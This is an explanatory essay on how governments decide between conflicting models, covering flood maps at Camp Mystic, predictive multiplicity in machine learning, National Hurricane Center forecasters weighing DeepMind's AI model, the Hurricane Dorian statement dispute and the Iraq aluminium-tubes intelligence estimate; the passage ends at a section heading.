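# Who decides when models disagree in government

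## Why models disagree and what it means to have the final say

Governments rely on models in most areas of policy. Weather services use them to forecast storms, budget offices to estimate what a law will cost, regulators to set limits on pollutants, and courts and welfare agencies to score people. Two models of the same thing often give different answers, and someone has to decide which answer the government will act on. Sometimes a statute names that person, but in other settings the choice depends on custom, a rule officials wrote years earlier, or whoever configured the software. The problem is older than artificial intelligence, and much of the thinking about it comes from environmental law, statistics and the philosophy of science.

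FEMA, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, and First Street, a New York company that models climate risk, mapped the flood risk at Camp Mystic, a summer camp on the Guadalupe River in Texas, differently. FEMA maps the 100-year floodplain, which the American Flood Coalition's *Charting unknown waters* defines as land with a 1 per cent or greater chance of flooding each year. At least 12 of the camp's structures on the Guadalupe were fully inside that floodplain and a few more were partly inside, according to an Associated Press analysis in OPB's *FEMA removed dozens of Camp Mystic buildings from 100-year flood map* (2025). In First Street's model, nearly all of that site was at risk. FEMA had also removed dozens of the camp's buildings from its map after the camp appealed. Michigan Public's *Camp Mystic asked to remove buildings from government flood maps despite risk* (2025) explained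 that such a removal can end an owner's obligation to carry flood insurance. On 4 July 2025, flash floods swept the camp and killed more than two dozen campers and counsellors, along with its owner.

Both maps come from models. A model is any formal method, from a budget formula to a neural network, that turns data and assumptions into an estimate, a score or a classification. Final authority is the recognised power to settle which answer the government will act on. FEMA had final authority over the insurance requirement, so First Street's map might have alarmed a parent but created no federal duty to insure. Adjudication means deciding between conflicting answers after weighing the reasons for each. An agency can hold final authority without ever adjudicating if it never looks at a rival model. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision and face consequences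 for it. Accountability and final authority can also lie with different parties, for instance when a supplier's settings determine an outcome that a caseworker then has to defend.

An override is a human decision that departs from what a system recommends. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, or to miss what it does not flag. Where this bias is strong, staff may have a formal right to override the system, but its output in effect becomes the decision.

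### Four sources of disagreement

Models may disagree because modellers start from different data. FEMA's maps have for decades left out rainfall and flash flooding, according to The Public's Radio's *New Data Reveals FEMA Missed Major Flood Risks at Camp Mystic*, and Jeremy Porter of First Street told the Associated Press that they underestimate flood risk for this reason. Porter's company makes the rival map, so he has an interest in saying this, and a map that shows more danger isn't necessarily more accurate. Schubert, Mach and Sanders (2024), in *National-scale flood hazard data unfit for urban risk management*, compared two flood models of Los Angeles and found that they agreed on whether a property was in the 100-year floodplain in only 24 per cent of cases. They concluded that estimates of exposure grow less certain at finer scales, which would include the scale of a single cabin.

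Modellers with the same data can disagree because they make different assumptions. Regulators of toxic chemicals usually have to estimate the risk to people at low doses from tests on animals at high doses. Carrington (1997), in *An Administrative View of Model Uncertainty in Public Health*, plots five standard curves for making such estimates. These curves can lie close together at the doses tested and diverge at lower doses, where there are no observations to choose between them. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) by default assumes a straight line, so that any dose above zero carries some risk of cancer. In 1998 it used that assumption to set a standard of zero for chloroform in drinking water. An industry group, the Chlorine Chemistry Council, argued that the evidence pointed to a threshold below which chloroform causes no cancer, and in 2000 a federal appeals court overturned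 the standard.

Some differences between models are arbitrary. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) lists the developer's choice of dataset and technical settings, along with the random numbers usually involved in training, among the causes of what researchers call predictive multiplicity, in which several about equally accurate machine-learning models give different answers for the same person or case. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) compares such a design choice to a coin flip that the developer performs once and builds into the model. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) cites a finding that, on three datasets, risk scores varied by more than 10 per cent for between 82 and 100 per cent of the samples, depending on the model. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) points out that developers typically deploy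 one model without considering the equally valid alternatives. A job applicant rejected by one firm's software can try another firm, but someone before a court usually has no second court to try, which is why *Systemizing Multiplicity* treats arbitrariness in law and medicine as the graver problem.

Finally, two models may estimate different things. One may estimate the chance that a river leaves its banks, while another estimates the chance that water reaches a cabin from any source, including a creek after heavy rain. Both estimates can be right. The flood maps differ in what they estimate as well as in their data, and real disputes seldom fit into just one category.

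It still helps to know why the models disagree, because the remedies differ. Better measurements may resolve a disagreement about data. If the models rest on different assumptions, the agency has to give reasons for preferring one set, and often has to judge which error would be worse. If the difference is arbitrary, no fact about the case favours either model, so the agency has to justify its choice on other grounds, perhaps by following a rule. If the models were built to answer different questions, someone has to decide what the government wants to know.

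### Equal accuracy does not mean agreement

Suppose two yes/no models classify the same 1,000 cases and each is wrong on 100, so both are 90 per cent accurate. They disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong, so they could disagree on anywhere from no cases, if all their errors coincide, to 200, if none do. If they share *k* errors, they disagree on 200 − 2*k* cases.

| Errors in common | Cases in dispute | Cases with no dispute but a wrong answer |
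|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0 |
| 10 | 180 | 10 |
| 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 |

If the models erred independently, they would be expected to share ten errors. In every row, each model is right on exactly half of the disputed cases, so an official who always follows the same model makes 100 errors, and one who tosses a coin does no worse on average. A perfect adjudicator could reduce the total to the shared errors. That would cut it from 100 to zero in the top row but leave it at 100 in the bottom row, the only one where the models never disagree and so nobody receives a warning.

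Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) prove in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* that the share of cases on which a competing model disagrees with the model in use cannot exceed twice the error rate of the model in use, plus any extra error tolerated in the competitor. With an error rate of 10 per cent and no extra tolerance, the limit is 20 per cent, which gives the 200 cases above.

Their example has 100 data points with two yes/no features, and the correct answer is yes when exactly one feature is present. The models are linear, so each separates yes from no with a single straight line, and no straight line gets all four combinations of features right. The four best lines each misclassify a different group of 25 points. Any two of them disagree on 50 points, the most possible for two models that each make 25 errors. For every one of the 100 points, some pair of these equally good models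 disagrees.

*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) suggests that disagreement among good models may be a sign that a case is difficult. An agency could use such disagreement to pick out files for a closer look, but models can also disagree about easy cases. In the illustration from Marx and colleagues, a rule that asks whether exactly one feature is present classifies all 100 points correctly. The models disagree because they use straight lines, which can't separate the two classes.

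### Disputes that events settle, and disputes that they do not

When two weather models predict that a storm will make landfall in different places, forecasters can see which was closer once the storm arrives. *Scientific Models and Decision-Making* (Winsberg and Harvard, 2024) describes how they use such comparisons to score models on three measures: the average size of the error, any consistent lean in one direction, and whether rain falls on 70 per cent of the occasions when the model gives it a 70 per cent chance. Forecasters can check a weather model nearly every day, but climate modellers can make a comparable check only about once a decade. Governments also ask climate modellers how the climate would have behaved under emissions that never occurred, and those answers can't be checked at all.

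Flood maps are somewhere in between. If floods in different years are independent, a building with a 1 per cent annual chance of flooding has about a 61 per cent chance of staying dry for fifty years, and a building with a 0.2 per cent chance has about a 90 per cent chance. Fifty years without a flood is therefore only weak evidence for the lower estimate, and one disastrous flood makes the higher estimate more likely but doesn't prove it.

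Other disputes can't be tested this way, even in principle. The cost of a law is the difference between what happens under it and a baseline, which is what analysts assume would have happened without it. Only one of the two ever happens, so later data can't show which baseline was right. A forecast can also become untestable because people act on it, as when a projection of deaths in an epidemic leads a government to close schools. Whoever has final authority over testable forecasts can build up a track record, but the public can judge the other forecasts only by the reasons given and the procedure followed.

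### The judgement inside a model

Reasons are hard to examine when officials present a model's output as fact. Wagner, Fisher and Pascual (2010), in *Misunderstanding Models in Environmental and Public Health Regulation*, argue that this mistake, which they call treating models as "truth machines", is widespread in US regulation. In response, they describe how a modeller would study the water quality of a river. She first decides which factors drive the system, such as oxygen, flow or depth, then where and how often to measure, and whether the existing data are adequate. Next she infers a mathematical relationship from noisy measurements. Each step involves judgement, and little of it is visible in the final number. Even two models that fit a straight line to the same data, such as data on mothers' exposure to mercury and their children's IQ, can describe the relationship very differently.

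The mistake leads courts to two opposite responses. Wagner and colleagues find that most courts accept an agency's model because it is mathematical, while a few reject a model as soon as they see that it contains uncertainty. In 1983 a federal appeals court struck down a ban on urea-formaldehyde insulation in homes and schools because the cancer estimate rested on one large study of rats. The judges held that precise estimates require precise data. Agencies learn from both kinds of ruling to hide the judgement in their models. They also gain a defence against critics, which Wagner and colleagues sum up as the "model made me do it". Nobody can then be held accountable, because officials point to the model and its assumptions are hidden.

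A federal court offered a better test in 1993. An agency may rely on a computer model if it discloses the data and assumptions, takes public comment, and "ensures that the ultimate decision rests with the agency, not the computer model". The last condition is hard to verify because an agency that adopts every output unchanged can still claim the decision as its own.

Much of this evidence comes from court opinions, so it over-represents the disputes that people fought hardest. Wagner and colleagues also acknowledge that agencies sometimes use models well. Regulators have good reason to want a single answer, because those with statutory deadlines cannot wait for scientists to agree. Carrington, who worked at the US Food and Drug Administration, observes that discussion of a contentious matter may have to be cut short. But an official who sees a single number does not know that there was anything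 to decide, because, as Carrington also holds, the results of one model can never show how much depends on the choice of model.

Winsberg and Harvard supply a standard for that adjudication. They hold that a model has to be adequate for a purpose, even if it is not true. A full statement of the purpose names a task, a degree of accuracy and a range of cases. A subway map, for example, distorts distances but is excellent for planning a change of trains. A very simple model of the Earth's energy balance gives a temperature of about −18°C, when the actual average is nearer 15°C. That error makes the model useless for predicting temperature, but it is still adequate for explaining why a planet settles at a stable one.

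Their harder example dates from April 2020, when the biologist Carl Bergstrom posted results from a simple epidemic model. In that model a 30-day lockdown cut the share of people who would catch Covid-19 from 90 to 70 per cent, and Bergstrom applied the result to India. Winsberg and Harvard object that the model left out too much, such as differences in how many contacts people have, to support such precise figures. They add that even perfect figures might not have been enough, because a government that also cared about hunger, schooling and deaths from other causes needed a model that covered them. Bergstrom was not advising the Indian government, and Winsberg and Harvard read the model's purpose into his posts, so the example is better evidence for the concept than against him. It shows that adequacy depends partly on the values of whoever has to decide. Two models may therefore each be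 adequate for a different official, and comparing their accuracy will not show which official should prevail.

Final authority may rest with a specialist on duty who looks at several models and issues one forecast, a group of agencies that vote, or an elected politician who substitutes one set of assumptions for another. Some procedures require people to follow the model's output. Others follow a rule that officials adopted in advance, such as a default model or a formula for weighting several. The final say may also belong to front-line staff who can override a score, or to a court or tribunal that reviews the decision afterwards. The person who selected or configured the software may have it without anyone having intended this, and a legislature may reserve it for people by statute. Several of these arrangements can apply in turn to the same dispute. When a British ministry and a royal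 commission disagreed about how to model people's exposure to crop spraying, a High Court judge ruled against the ministry in 2008, and the Court of Appeal overturned his ruling the following year.

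## Hurricane forecasts: a duty specialist chooses among the models

The US National Hurricane Center in Miami issues the official forecast for tropical cyclones in the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific. It is part of the National Weather Service, within the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). Its forecasters, called hurricane specialists, work in shifts, and the one on duty must turn the output of a dozen or more models into a single forecast. The specialist has the final say and may follow one model, blend several or depart from all of them. Within days, the public can compare the forecast and the models with what the storm did, and measure how much more or less accurate the specialist was than the models.

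For years the centre's forecasts were usually more accurate than any single model's. In 2025, when the centre began using an AI model built by Google DeepMind, that stopped being true for forecasts of storms' paths. The specialist kept the final say. Whether the specialist should still have it depends partly on what people need from a forecast besides accuracy.

### The six-hour cycle

Specialists start a new forecast at midnight, 6 a.m., noon and 6 p.m. UTC, and publish it three hours later. In the centre's traditional schedule, they receive the storm's position 45 minutes into the cycle, start the hurricane models at one hour and get results 20 minutes later. They begin coordinating with other offices at two hours, so they have about 40 minutes before then to compare the models and draft a forecast.

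The large physics-based models, which solve the equations of motion for the atmosphere on a supercomputer, are too slow for this timetable. The noon run of the Global Forecast System (GFS), the main American one, reaches the specialist at about 4 p.m., an hour after the noon forecast has gone out. The centre calls such a model "late". As the National Hurricane Center's *NHC Track and Intensity Models* explains, forecasters use an adjusted version of the previous run instead. For the noon forecast they take the 6 a.m. run, which includes a prediction for noon, and shift it so that this prediction matches the storm's observed position and strength. If the 6 a.m. run put the storm 20 nautical miles too far north at noon, the predicted track moves south to fit. (A nautical mile is 1.85 kilometres.)

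The adjustment works for runs up to 12 hours old, so a midnight run can be used for the 6 a.m. and noon forecasts but not the 6 p.m. one. The GFS runs every six hours and the main European model every twelve. Some of the disagreement the specialist sees may therefore arise only because one model's run is older than another's.

### How consensus forecasts work

The specialist also receives consensus forecasts, each of which combines the forecasts of several models. A simple consensus gives every available member equal weight. In June 2026 the centre's simple consensus for track, the path of the storm's centre, had six members: DeepMind's model, the European and British global models, an average of many runs of the American global model, and two American hurricane models.

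Averaging helps when models err in different directions. If one model puts a storm 60 nautical miles west of its actual position and another puts it 40 miles east, their average is only 10 miles off. If both err to the west, by the same distances, the average is 50 miles off, which is worse than the better model alone. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), Hogsett, then the centre's science and operations officer, gave the benefit of differing errors as a reason for using AI models. These models learn patterns from past weather instead of solving equations, so they tend to make different errors from the physics-based models.

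A corrected consensus also takes account of each model's record. Simon, Penny and colleagues (2018), in *A Description of the Real-Time HFIP Corrected Consensus Approach (HCCA)*, describe the centre's main one, which gives its members unequal weights based on a set of past forecasts. It also tries to remove each member's habitual error. A simplified version for two models is:

corrected forecast = *w*₁(*f*₁ − *b*₁) + *w*₂(*f*₂ − *b*₂)

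Here *f* is a model's forecast, *b* its average past error and *w* its weight. Suppose one model predicts winds of 100 knots but averages 10 knots too low, while the other predicts 120 knots and has an average error of zero. The corrected forecasts are 110 and 120 knots. If the first model has three-quarters of the weight, the consensus is 112.5 knots, while a simple average of the raw forecasts is 110.

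The centre's staff still make choices within these formulas when they review the member models before each season. Dan Brown, the centre's operations chief, told the news agency AFP that they added DeepMind's model to some of the consensus forecasts in 2026 (*AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, The Straits Times, 2026). In the simple track consensus, the model counts for one-sixth when all the members are available, the same as models it had clearly beaten the year before. It is not among the 11 members of HCCA on the centre's June 2026 list.

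### From the guidance to the official forecast

The specialist uses judgment, not a formula, to get from these models to the official forecast. Brown described specialists using experience to decide which models best capture a given storm, and then blending those. They also study satellite images and measurements from aircraft that fly into the storm. They start from the previous official forecast and prefer to change it gradually. The new forecast gives the position of the storm's centre and its maximum sustained wind at eight times between 12 and 120 hours ahead. The specialist explains the reasoning in a written discussion and signs it by name.

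Specialists had to choose among models when forecasting Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025 with winds of 185 miles per hour. A week before landfall the models disagreed about its path, according to Michigan Public's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends* (2025), and DeepMind's model got both the path and the strength right. Freedman (2025), in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*, reported that the specialists cited this model as a reason for greater confidence. When Melissa had only just become a Category 1 hurricane, they predicted that it would reach Category 5, the top of the scale. The centre had never made that prediction so early in a hurricane's development. Hogsett cautioned against judging any model by one storm, and the centre's season-long figures are a better test.

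### The skill formula

An average error in miles can't show on its own whether forecasters did well, because some storms are harder to predict than others. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, therefore compare each error with that of a baseline:

skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline for track forecasts is CLIPER5, a statistical model that uses the behaviour of past storms and the present storm's recent motion but nothing about the current state of the atmosphere. In the Atlantic in 2025, CLIPER5's 48-hour forecasts were off by an average of 190.6 nautical miles, and the official forecasts were off by 53.4. The official forecasts' skill was therefore 100 × (190.6 − 53.4) / 190.6, or 72 per cent. A score of zero means the forecast was no better than the baseline, and a negative score means it was worse.

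The figures for intensity, or maximum wind speed, show why the baseline matters. At 48 hours the official error in the Atlantic was 13.7 knots, up from an average of 10.0 over the previous five years. The error of the intensity baseline, a similar statistical model, also rose, from 16.5 to 23.1 knots, because so many storms strengthened suddenly. Measured against that baseline, skill went up slightly, from 39.4 to 40.7 per cent.

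Some critics have argued that a consensus forecast would be a better baseline than CLIPER5 for judging forecasters. Cangialosi and colleagues defend CLIPER5 as a measure of how hard a season was to forecast. Between 1990 and 2009 its errors accounted for 67 per cent of the year-to-year variation in official track errors at 24 hours, though only 23 per cent at 120 hours. This is a good reason to use it to compare seasons, but nobody proposes to replace the specialist with CLIPER5. Deciding whether to keep the specialist requires comparing the official forecast with the models the centre could publish instead, and the 2025 report gives the errors needed to do that.

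| Baseline for the official Atlantic track forecast, 2025 | Skill at 48 hours | Skill at 120 hours |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPER5 | 74% | 61% |
| Simple consensus | 18% | 11% |
| HCCA | 6% | −4% |
| DeepMind's model | −19% | 3% |

These figures cover only the forecasts for which every model was available, 135 at 48 hours and 59 at 120 hours, so the score against CLIPER5 differs slightly from the 72 per cent above. The specialists were slightly more accurate than the best consensus at two days, but not at five. DeepMind's model was much more accurate than both at two days.

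### What DeepMind's model did in 2025

DeepMind's forecast is the average of 50 runs of its model. Cangialosi and colleagues write that it "slightly outperformed" the official Atlantic track forecast from 12 to 72 hours. The gap was slight at 12 hours, but from 24 to 72 hours DeepMind's errors were 15 to 18 per cent smaller. "Slightly" makes more sense as a description of skill against CLIPER5. At 48 hours, DeepMind's model scored 78 per cent and the official forecast 74, and the difference in distance was just under 8 nautical miles. The official forecast beat the main consensus forecasts at every point up to 96 hours, and HCCA was the only one of them to beat it at 120 hours.

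In the eastern Pacific the specialists had one of their most accurate seasons ever, with record low track errors from 24 to 120 hours. DeepMind's model still beat them from 48 hours onwards, with errors 27 per cent smaller at 96 hours and 22 per cent smaller at 120. For intensity, the official forecast in the Atlantic was the best at 12 and 96 hours and about level with DeepMind's model in between. In the eastern Pacific it was more accurate than DeepMind's at all eight forecast times.

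The centre still claims to beat every model. In the question-and-answer page, Hogsett described the official forecast as "surpassing any individual model forecast", and the centre's guide to its models, updated in June 2026, makes a similar claim about average errors. Hogsett was referring to verification over many storms, and the claim holds for the models with records covering all three seasons from 2023 to 2025. The best of these for Atlantic track, the European model, had about 5 per cent less skill than the official forecast. DeepMind's model was too new for that comparison. But the centre's own report, published two months before it updated the guide, contradicts the claim for track in 2025.

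Specialists could consult DeepMind's forecasts for most of the 2025 season, so the official forecast was also not independent of the model that beat it. The gap between them reflects the times when specialists departed from the model. Their caution about relying on it was reasonable in its first season, since they had no track record to judge it by.

### The 2026 season

By 2026 the specialists had that record, and DeepMind's model still led on track forecasts. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports figures compiled by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre, which cover the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific together up to 6 September. The article puts the model's advantage over the official track forecast at up to 30 per cent for five-day forecasts. On intensity, the model was only about as accurate as the official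 forecast, and HCCA did best.

Most of this evidence probably comes from the Pacific. The Atlantic's only hurricane of the season came on 7 October, according to WSB Radio's *Atlantic sees fewest named storms since 2014* (2026), while the eastern Pacific had ten.

Hurricane Lowell passed close to the Hawaiian islands of Kauai and Niihau in early September, after its track had shifted well to the east in the three days before. DeepMind's model had much smaller track errors for Lowell than the official forecast, but its forecasts jumped around from run to run before settling on the eastward shift, while the specialists moved theirs steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecast had found the right track sooner, and with steadier timing. A model can have a smaller average error over a storm's life and still be less useful for one place at one time.

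Hurricane Isaias gave the AI models a clearer success. It came ashore near Destin, Florida, on 9 October as a Category 2 storm. Physics-based models had favoured a weaker, slower storm that would strike further west, towards Mississippi or Louisiana. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) presents an analysis by HurriLab, a weather technology company, in which DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours three days ahead. The European and American physics-based ensembles, which are sets of slightly varied runs, were at least 24 hours too late. The results are preliminary, and Hogsett, who founded HurriLab in June 2026 after leading the introduction of AI models at the centre, has a professional interest in the models' success. The centre's blended forecast predicted Isaias's strength better than DeepMind's model did, the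 centre's director, Michael Brennan, said in KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026).

In mid-October, Lowry reported, again using Franklin's preliminary figures, that DeepMind's model was still more accurate than the official track forecast across all storms in both oceans. The centre's verification of the 2025 season is dated 30 March 2026, so its verified figures for 2026 will probably come in spring 2027. With only one hurricane in the Atlantic, they will be of little use for judging intensity forecasts there.

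### What the specialist adds

The centre first argues that a specialist keeps the forecast steady. A county that starts an evacuation can't easily reverse it if a model shifts the storm's predicted track six hours later. Cangialosi and colleagues measured how much four- and five-day Atlantic forecasts changed from one cycle to the next in 2023–25. The official forecast was steadier and more accurate than the GFS, the European and British models and HCCA. It was also steadier than the simple consensus, and about as accurate. Their comparison leaves out DeepMind's model, so Lowell is the main published example of how steady that model is.

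Local 10 reports that the centre knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady. In the Atlantic in 2025, the accuracy gap was roughly 8 nautical miles at 48 hours, about when the centre issues a hurricane watch. That is small compared with the width of a hurricane. In the eastern Pacific, the gap at 120 hours was about 25 miles. Steadiness accounts for at most these amounts, since some of the gap must come from plain errors of judgement. An emergency manager might gladly accept that loss of accuracy, while a shipping company that can change course every six hours might prefer the jumpier, more accurate track. In Winsberg and Harvard's terms, the two forecasts are adequate for different purposes.

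Without a specialist, a program could produce a smoother track by averaging DeepMind's last two or three runs. The specialist is worth having if he or she can tell a real change in the storm's path from a temporary wobble in the model's forecasts sooner than such a program could. Franklin's reading of Lowell suggests that a specialist did this once.

The centre also argues that a warning needs more than a storm's track. In *What the Models Do and What they Don’t Do*, Cangialosi showed an audience DeepMind's forecast for Melissa and asked whether it was enough information to make decisions. Residents need to know about storm surge, rain and wind where they live, and Brennan describes the specialists' job as translating the forecast into those hazards. This is a strong argument for having people write the warnings, but a weaker one for letting them change the track, since a specialist could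 accept DeepMind's track and base the warnings on it.

The argument that specialists know when a model is failing has its best support in rapid intensification, when a storm's winds rise by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. Cangialosi and colleagues score these forecasts with the critical success index:

index = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

If ten storms intensify rapidly and a forecaster predicts six of them, but also predicts rapid intensification in two storms where it doesn't happen, the index is 6 / (6 + 4 + 2), or 0.5. In both oceans, the official forecasts for 2023–25 correctly predicted more cases of rapid intensification and scored higher than the models available at the time. DeepMind's model was available for only the last of those three seasons.

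A study from the University at Albany suggests that DeepMind's model also struggles with rapid intensification. 中村 (2026) reports in *AIの台風予報は、どこまで頼りになるか* that the researchers compared the model's forecasts with storms worldwide from June 2022 to May 2026. Its average error for wind speed was smaller than that of NOAA's hurricane model at every lead time from one to five days. But it tended to predict winds that were too weak, especially at longer lead times, and it underestimated rapid intensification. Its predicted ranges were also too narrow, so actual winds fell outside them more often than they should have. The researchers tested an older version, and the newer one may behave differently. Brian Tang, who led the study, argued that forecasters who know about such a bias can allow for it.

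A corrected consensus can also allow for a model's bias if the bias is constant. But a formula has few past cases from which to correct a fault that appears only in rare storms, so a specialist with aircraft data may have an advantage there. The specialist has less information for judging an AI model than a physics-based one. Franklin calls AI models "something like a black box" because forecasters can't see how they reach an answer. In his slides, Cangialosi rates DeepMind's model as good for track and intensity but poor for analysing the environment around a storm, which forecasters use to explain why it might strengthen or turn.

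The centre also could not safely adopt a rule of following AI models in general. According to Local 10, the European centre's AI model was worse at predicting intensity than a simple statistical baseline before its developers introduced a correction in August 2026. The best model for five-day tracks has also often changed from one season to the next, according to Cangialosi's slides.

The evidence supports the specialist's judgement more strongly on intensity and warnings than on track. DeepMind's model has given the most accurate track forecasts for two seasons, so a specialist who departs from it should have a reason specific to the storm. Annual averages can't show how good those reasons are, because one departure that averts a disaster could offset many that each make the forecast slightly worse. The centre could find out by recording every large departure from DeepMind's track and the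 reason for it, then comparing the accuracy of the specialist's forecast with DeepMind's at the end of the season.

### How verification makes the forecaster answerable

The National Hurricane Center already does more than most agencies to expose its mistakes. After each season, its staff reconstruct every storm's path and strength, which they call the best track, and compare each forecast with it. If a storm did something unexpected and the specialist issued a special forecast between the regular ones, the original still counts. Staff compare models on the same set of forecasts, so no model can score better by missing the difficult ones. The annual reports are public, and the centre's *Forecast Verification* site provides a database of errors in its official forecasts, along with its performance goals.

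A 1993 federal law on government performance requires such goals. In 2025 the centre missed both of its Atlantic goals for 48 hours, narrowly for track (53.4 nautical miles against a goal of 52) and by more for intensity (13.7 knots against 10). Cangialosi and colleagues attribute the intensity miss mainly to the high share of rapid intensification, and the baseline's large error supports this explanation. The centre also uses past errors to draw the forecast cone on its public map, sizing it so that two-thirds of the official errors from the previous five years would fall inside. For 2026 the Atlantic circle at 48 hours shrank from 67 to 62 nautical miles, and a run of worse forecasts would widen it again.

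This system has limits. The centre scores its own forecasts, and the best track it scores them against involves some subjective smoothing. When it misses a goal, the published consequence is a paragraph of explanation. Verification also covers only the forecasts, not what officials claim about them. But outsiders can see the errors too, which is how Franklin could show that DeepMind's model was outperforming his former colleagues' forecasts.

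### The Dorian dispute

In September 2019 NOAA's leadership publicly contradicted its forecasters in a dispute that had little to do with models. On 1 September, as Hurricane Dorian approached the United States, President Trump tweeted that Alabama was among the states likely to be hit harder than anticipated. The official forecast showed the storm turning north along the Atlantic coast. About 20 minutes after the president's tweet, the National Weather Service office in Birmingham, Alabama, tweeted that Dorian would not affect the state. Its forecasters were responding to calls from worried residents and did not know that the president's tweet had prompted them.

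On 6 September NOAA issued an unsigned statement that sided with the president. It criticised the Birmingham office for speaking in absolute terms that were inconsistent with the probabilities in the best forecasts available. The criticism had a narrow basis, because the hurricane centre's maps had for several days shown a small chance of tropical-storm-force winds in part of Alabama. But the office was telling residents whether they needed to act, and its answer was right, since Dorian stayed far to the east.

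Two official inquiries reported in 2020. At NOAA's request, the National Academy of Public Administration, an independent body chartered by Congress, examined complaints under NOAA's scientific integrity policy. Its panel found that Neil Jacobs, then NOAA's acting administrator, and Julie Kay Roberts, then its communications director, had violated the policy. The panel also criticised the failure to involve the Birmingham office in drafting the statement. The inspector general of the Commerce Department, NOAA's parent department, found that the department had led a flawed process and had required NOAA to issue a statement that undercut the Weather Service's forecasts and did not serve NOAA's interests.

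The hurricane centre kept final authority over its forecast of Dorian's path, and nobody replaced that forecast in the way a Senate chairman replaced the official baseline for the cost of a tax law in 2025. But the leadership used its control over NOAA's public statements to disown forecasters whose message had been correct. The specialists had signed their Dorian forecasts by name, whereas investigators had to establish who was responsible for the statement. Jacobs is now NOAA's administrator, and in the agency's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) he praised its "unparalleled forecasting skill".

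## Iraq's aluminium tubes: intelligence agencies vote on a technical dispute

In 2001 American intelligence agencies began to disagree about why Iraq wanted a shipment of aluminium tubes, and they still disagreed when the United States invaded two years later. The CIA believed the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. The Energy Department, the government's main source of nuclear expertise, thought they were for artillery rockets. In October 2002 the agencies adopted the CIA's view by majority as their official answer, with the Energy Department dissenting.

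They gave that answer in a National Intelligence Estimate, which sets out the combined judgement of the intelligence agencies. Members of Congress had requested it before voting on whether to authorise a war. Most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and called its pursuit of the tubes "compelling evidence". The *Case Study* of Iraq by the WMD Commission, a presidential inquiry, concluded that the agencies were wrong, chiefly because they had misread the purpose of the tubes.

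### One set of tubes, two readings

Iraq had ordered 60,000 tubes of a high-strength aluminium alloy from a Chinese factory through traders in Jordan, where the authorities seized the first 2,000 or so. UN sanctions barred Iraq from importing such tubes in this way for any purpose, so the order's illegality did not show what the tubes were for.

The rotor of a centrifuge is a thin-walled tube that spins uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the form of uranium a weapon needs. CIA analysts compared Iraq's tubes with the rotors in two old designs, named after Gernot Zippe and Jesse Beams, who helped develop them. *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes* (Albright, 2003) gives the measurements. David Albright, a nuclear weapons analyst, publicly challenged the CIA's case before the war, but the later inquiries agreed with him that the tubes matched the rocket.

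| | Diameter | Length | Wall thickness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tubes Iraq ordered | 81 mm | 900 mm | 3.3 mm |
| Tubes Iraq already had for its 81 mm rocket | 81 mm | 900 mm | 3.3 mm |
| Zippe rotors, 1950s | 58 to 100 mm, depending on the version | Under about 400 mm for an 81 mm rotor | 0.3 to about 1 mm |
| Beams rotor, 1940s | About 78 mm (inside) | 1,016 mm | 6.3 mm |

The CIA's analysts likened the tubes' diameter to Zippe's centrifuge design and their length and thickness to Beams's. Levi (2004) objects in *Technical Difficulties* that a creature six feet tall and weighing 50 pounds isn't necessarily human just because some people are that tall and others weigh that little. Iraq's own history gave the CIA a better argument. Before 1991 Iraqi engineers had worked on a Beams centrifuge with aluminium walls more than 3 mm thick, and the old aluminium designs were the only ones they had built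 without much foreign help. They might therefore build what they knew how to build, even if it worked badly. The CIA also thought that Iraq had specified the tubes more precisely than any rocket required.

The Energy Department calculated that a centrifuge made with the tubes would separate only a fifth to a quarter as much uranium as the best machine Iraq had built before 1991. Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 of them to make enough uranium for one weapon a year, and the department thought a country starting a weapons programme was very unlikely to choose that route. Every centrifuge would also need bearings, end caps and a casing, and Albright points out that the agencies had not detected orders for large numbers of these parts. On the tubes' precision, the department replied that the specifications were looser than those for Iraq's earlier centrifuges, and that inexperienced engineers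 copying a foreign weapon often specify more precision than they need.

Everyone agreed that Iraq could make rotors from the tubes if it modified them. But that is weak evidence of a nuclear programme if Iraq could also make rockets from them. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely Iraq was to place this order for one purpose than for the other:

odds on centrifuges after the order = odds before × (chance of this order if for centrifuges / chance of this order if for rockets)

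Suppose two analysts both start with odds of 4 to 1 that the tubes are for centrifuges. One knows that the tubes match Iraq's existing rocket, and thinks a rocket programme would be ten times likelier than a centrifuge programme to order them. That divides her odds by ten, to 0.4 to 1, a probability of about 29 per cent. The other has never heard of the rocket, thinks a centrifuge programme would be five times likelier to order them, and ends at 20 to 1. A third analyst knows about the rocket and makes the same adjustment as the first, but starts at 50 to 1 and so still favours centrifuges by 5 to 1.

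These figures are invented, but some analysts did lack the fact about the rocket, and others did start with very high odds. After the 1991 Gulf War, the agencies discovered that Iraq had been much closer to a bomb than they had estimated, and they feared making the same mistake again. CIA analysts told the WMD Commission that only specific information from a well-placed, reliable source could have convinced them that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, CIA and Army analysts called this a cover story and treated it as further evidence of a nuclear purpose, even though Iraq would have said the same thing if it had been true.

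### Experts on both sides

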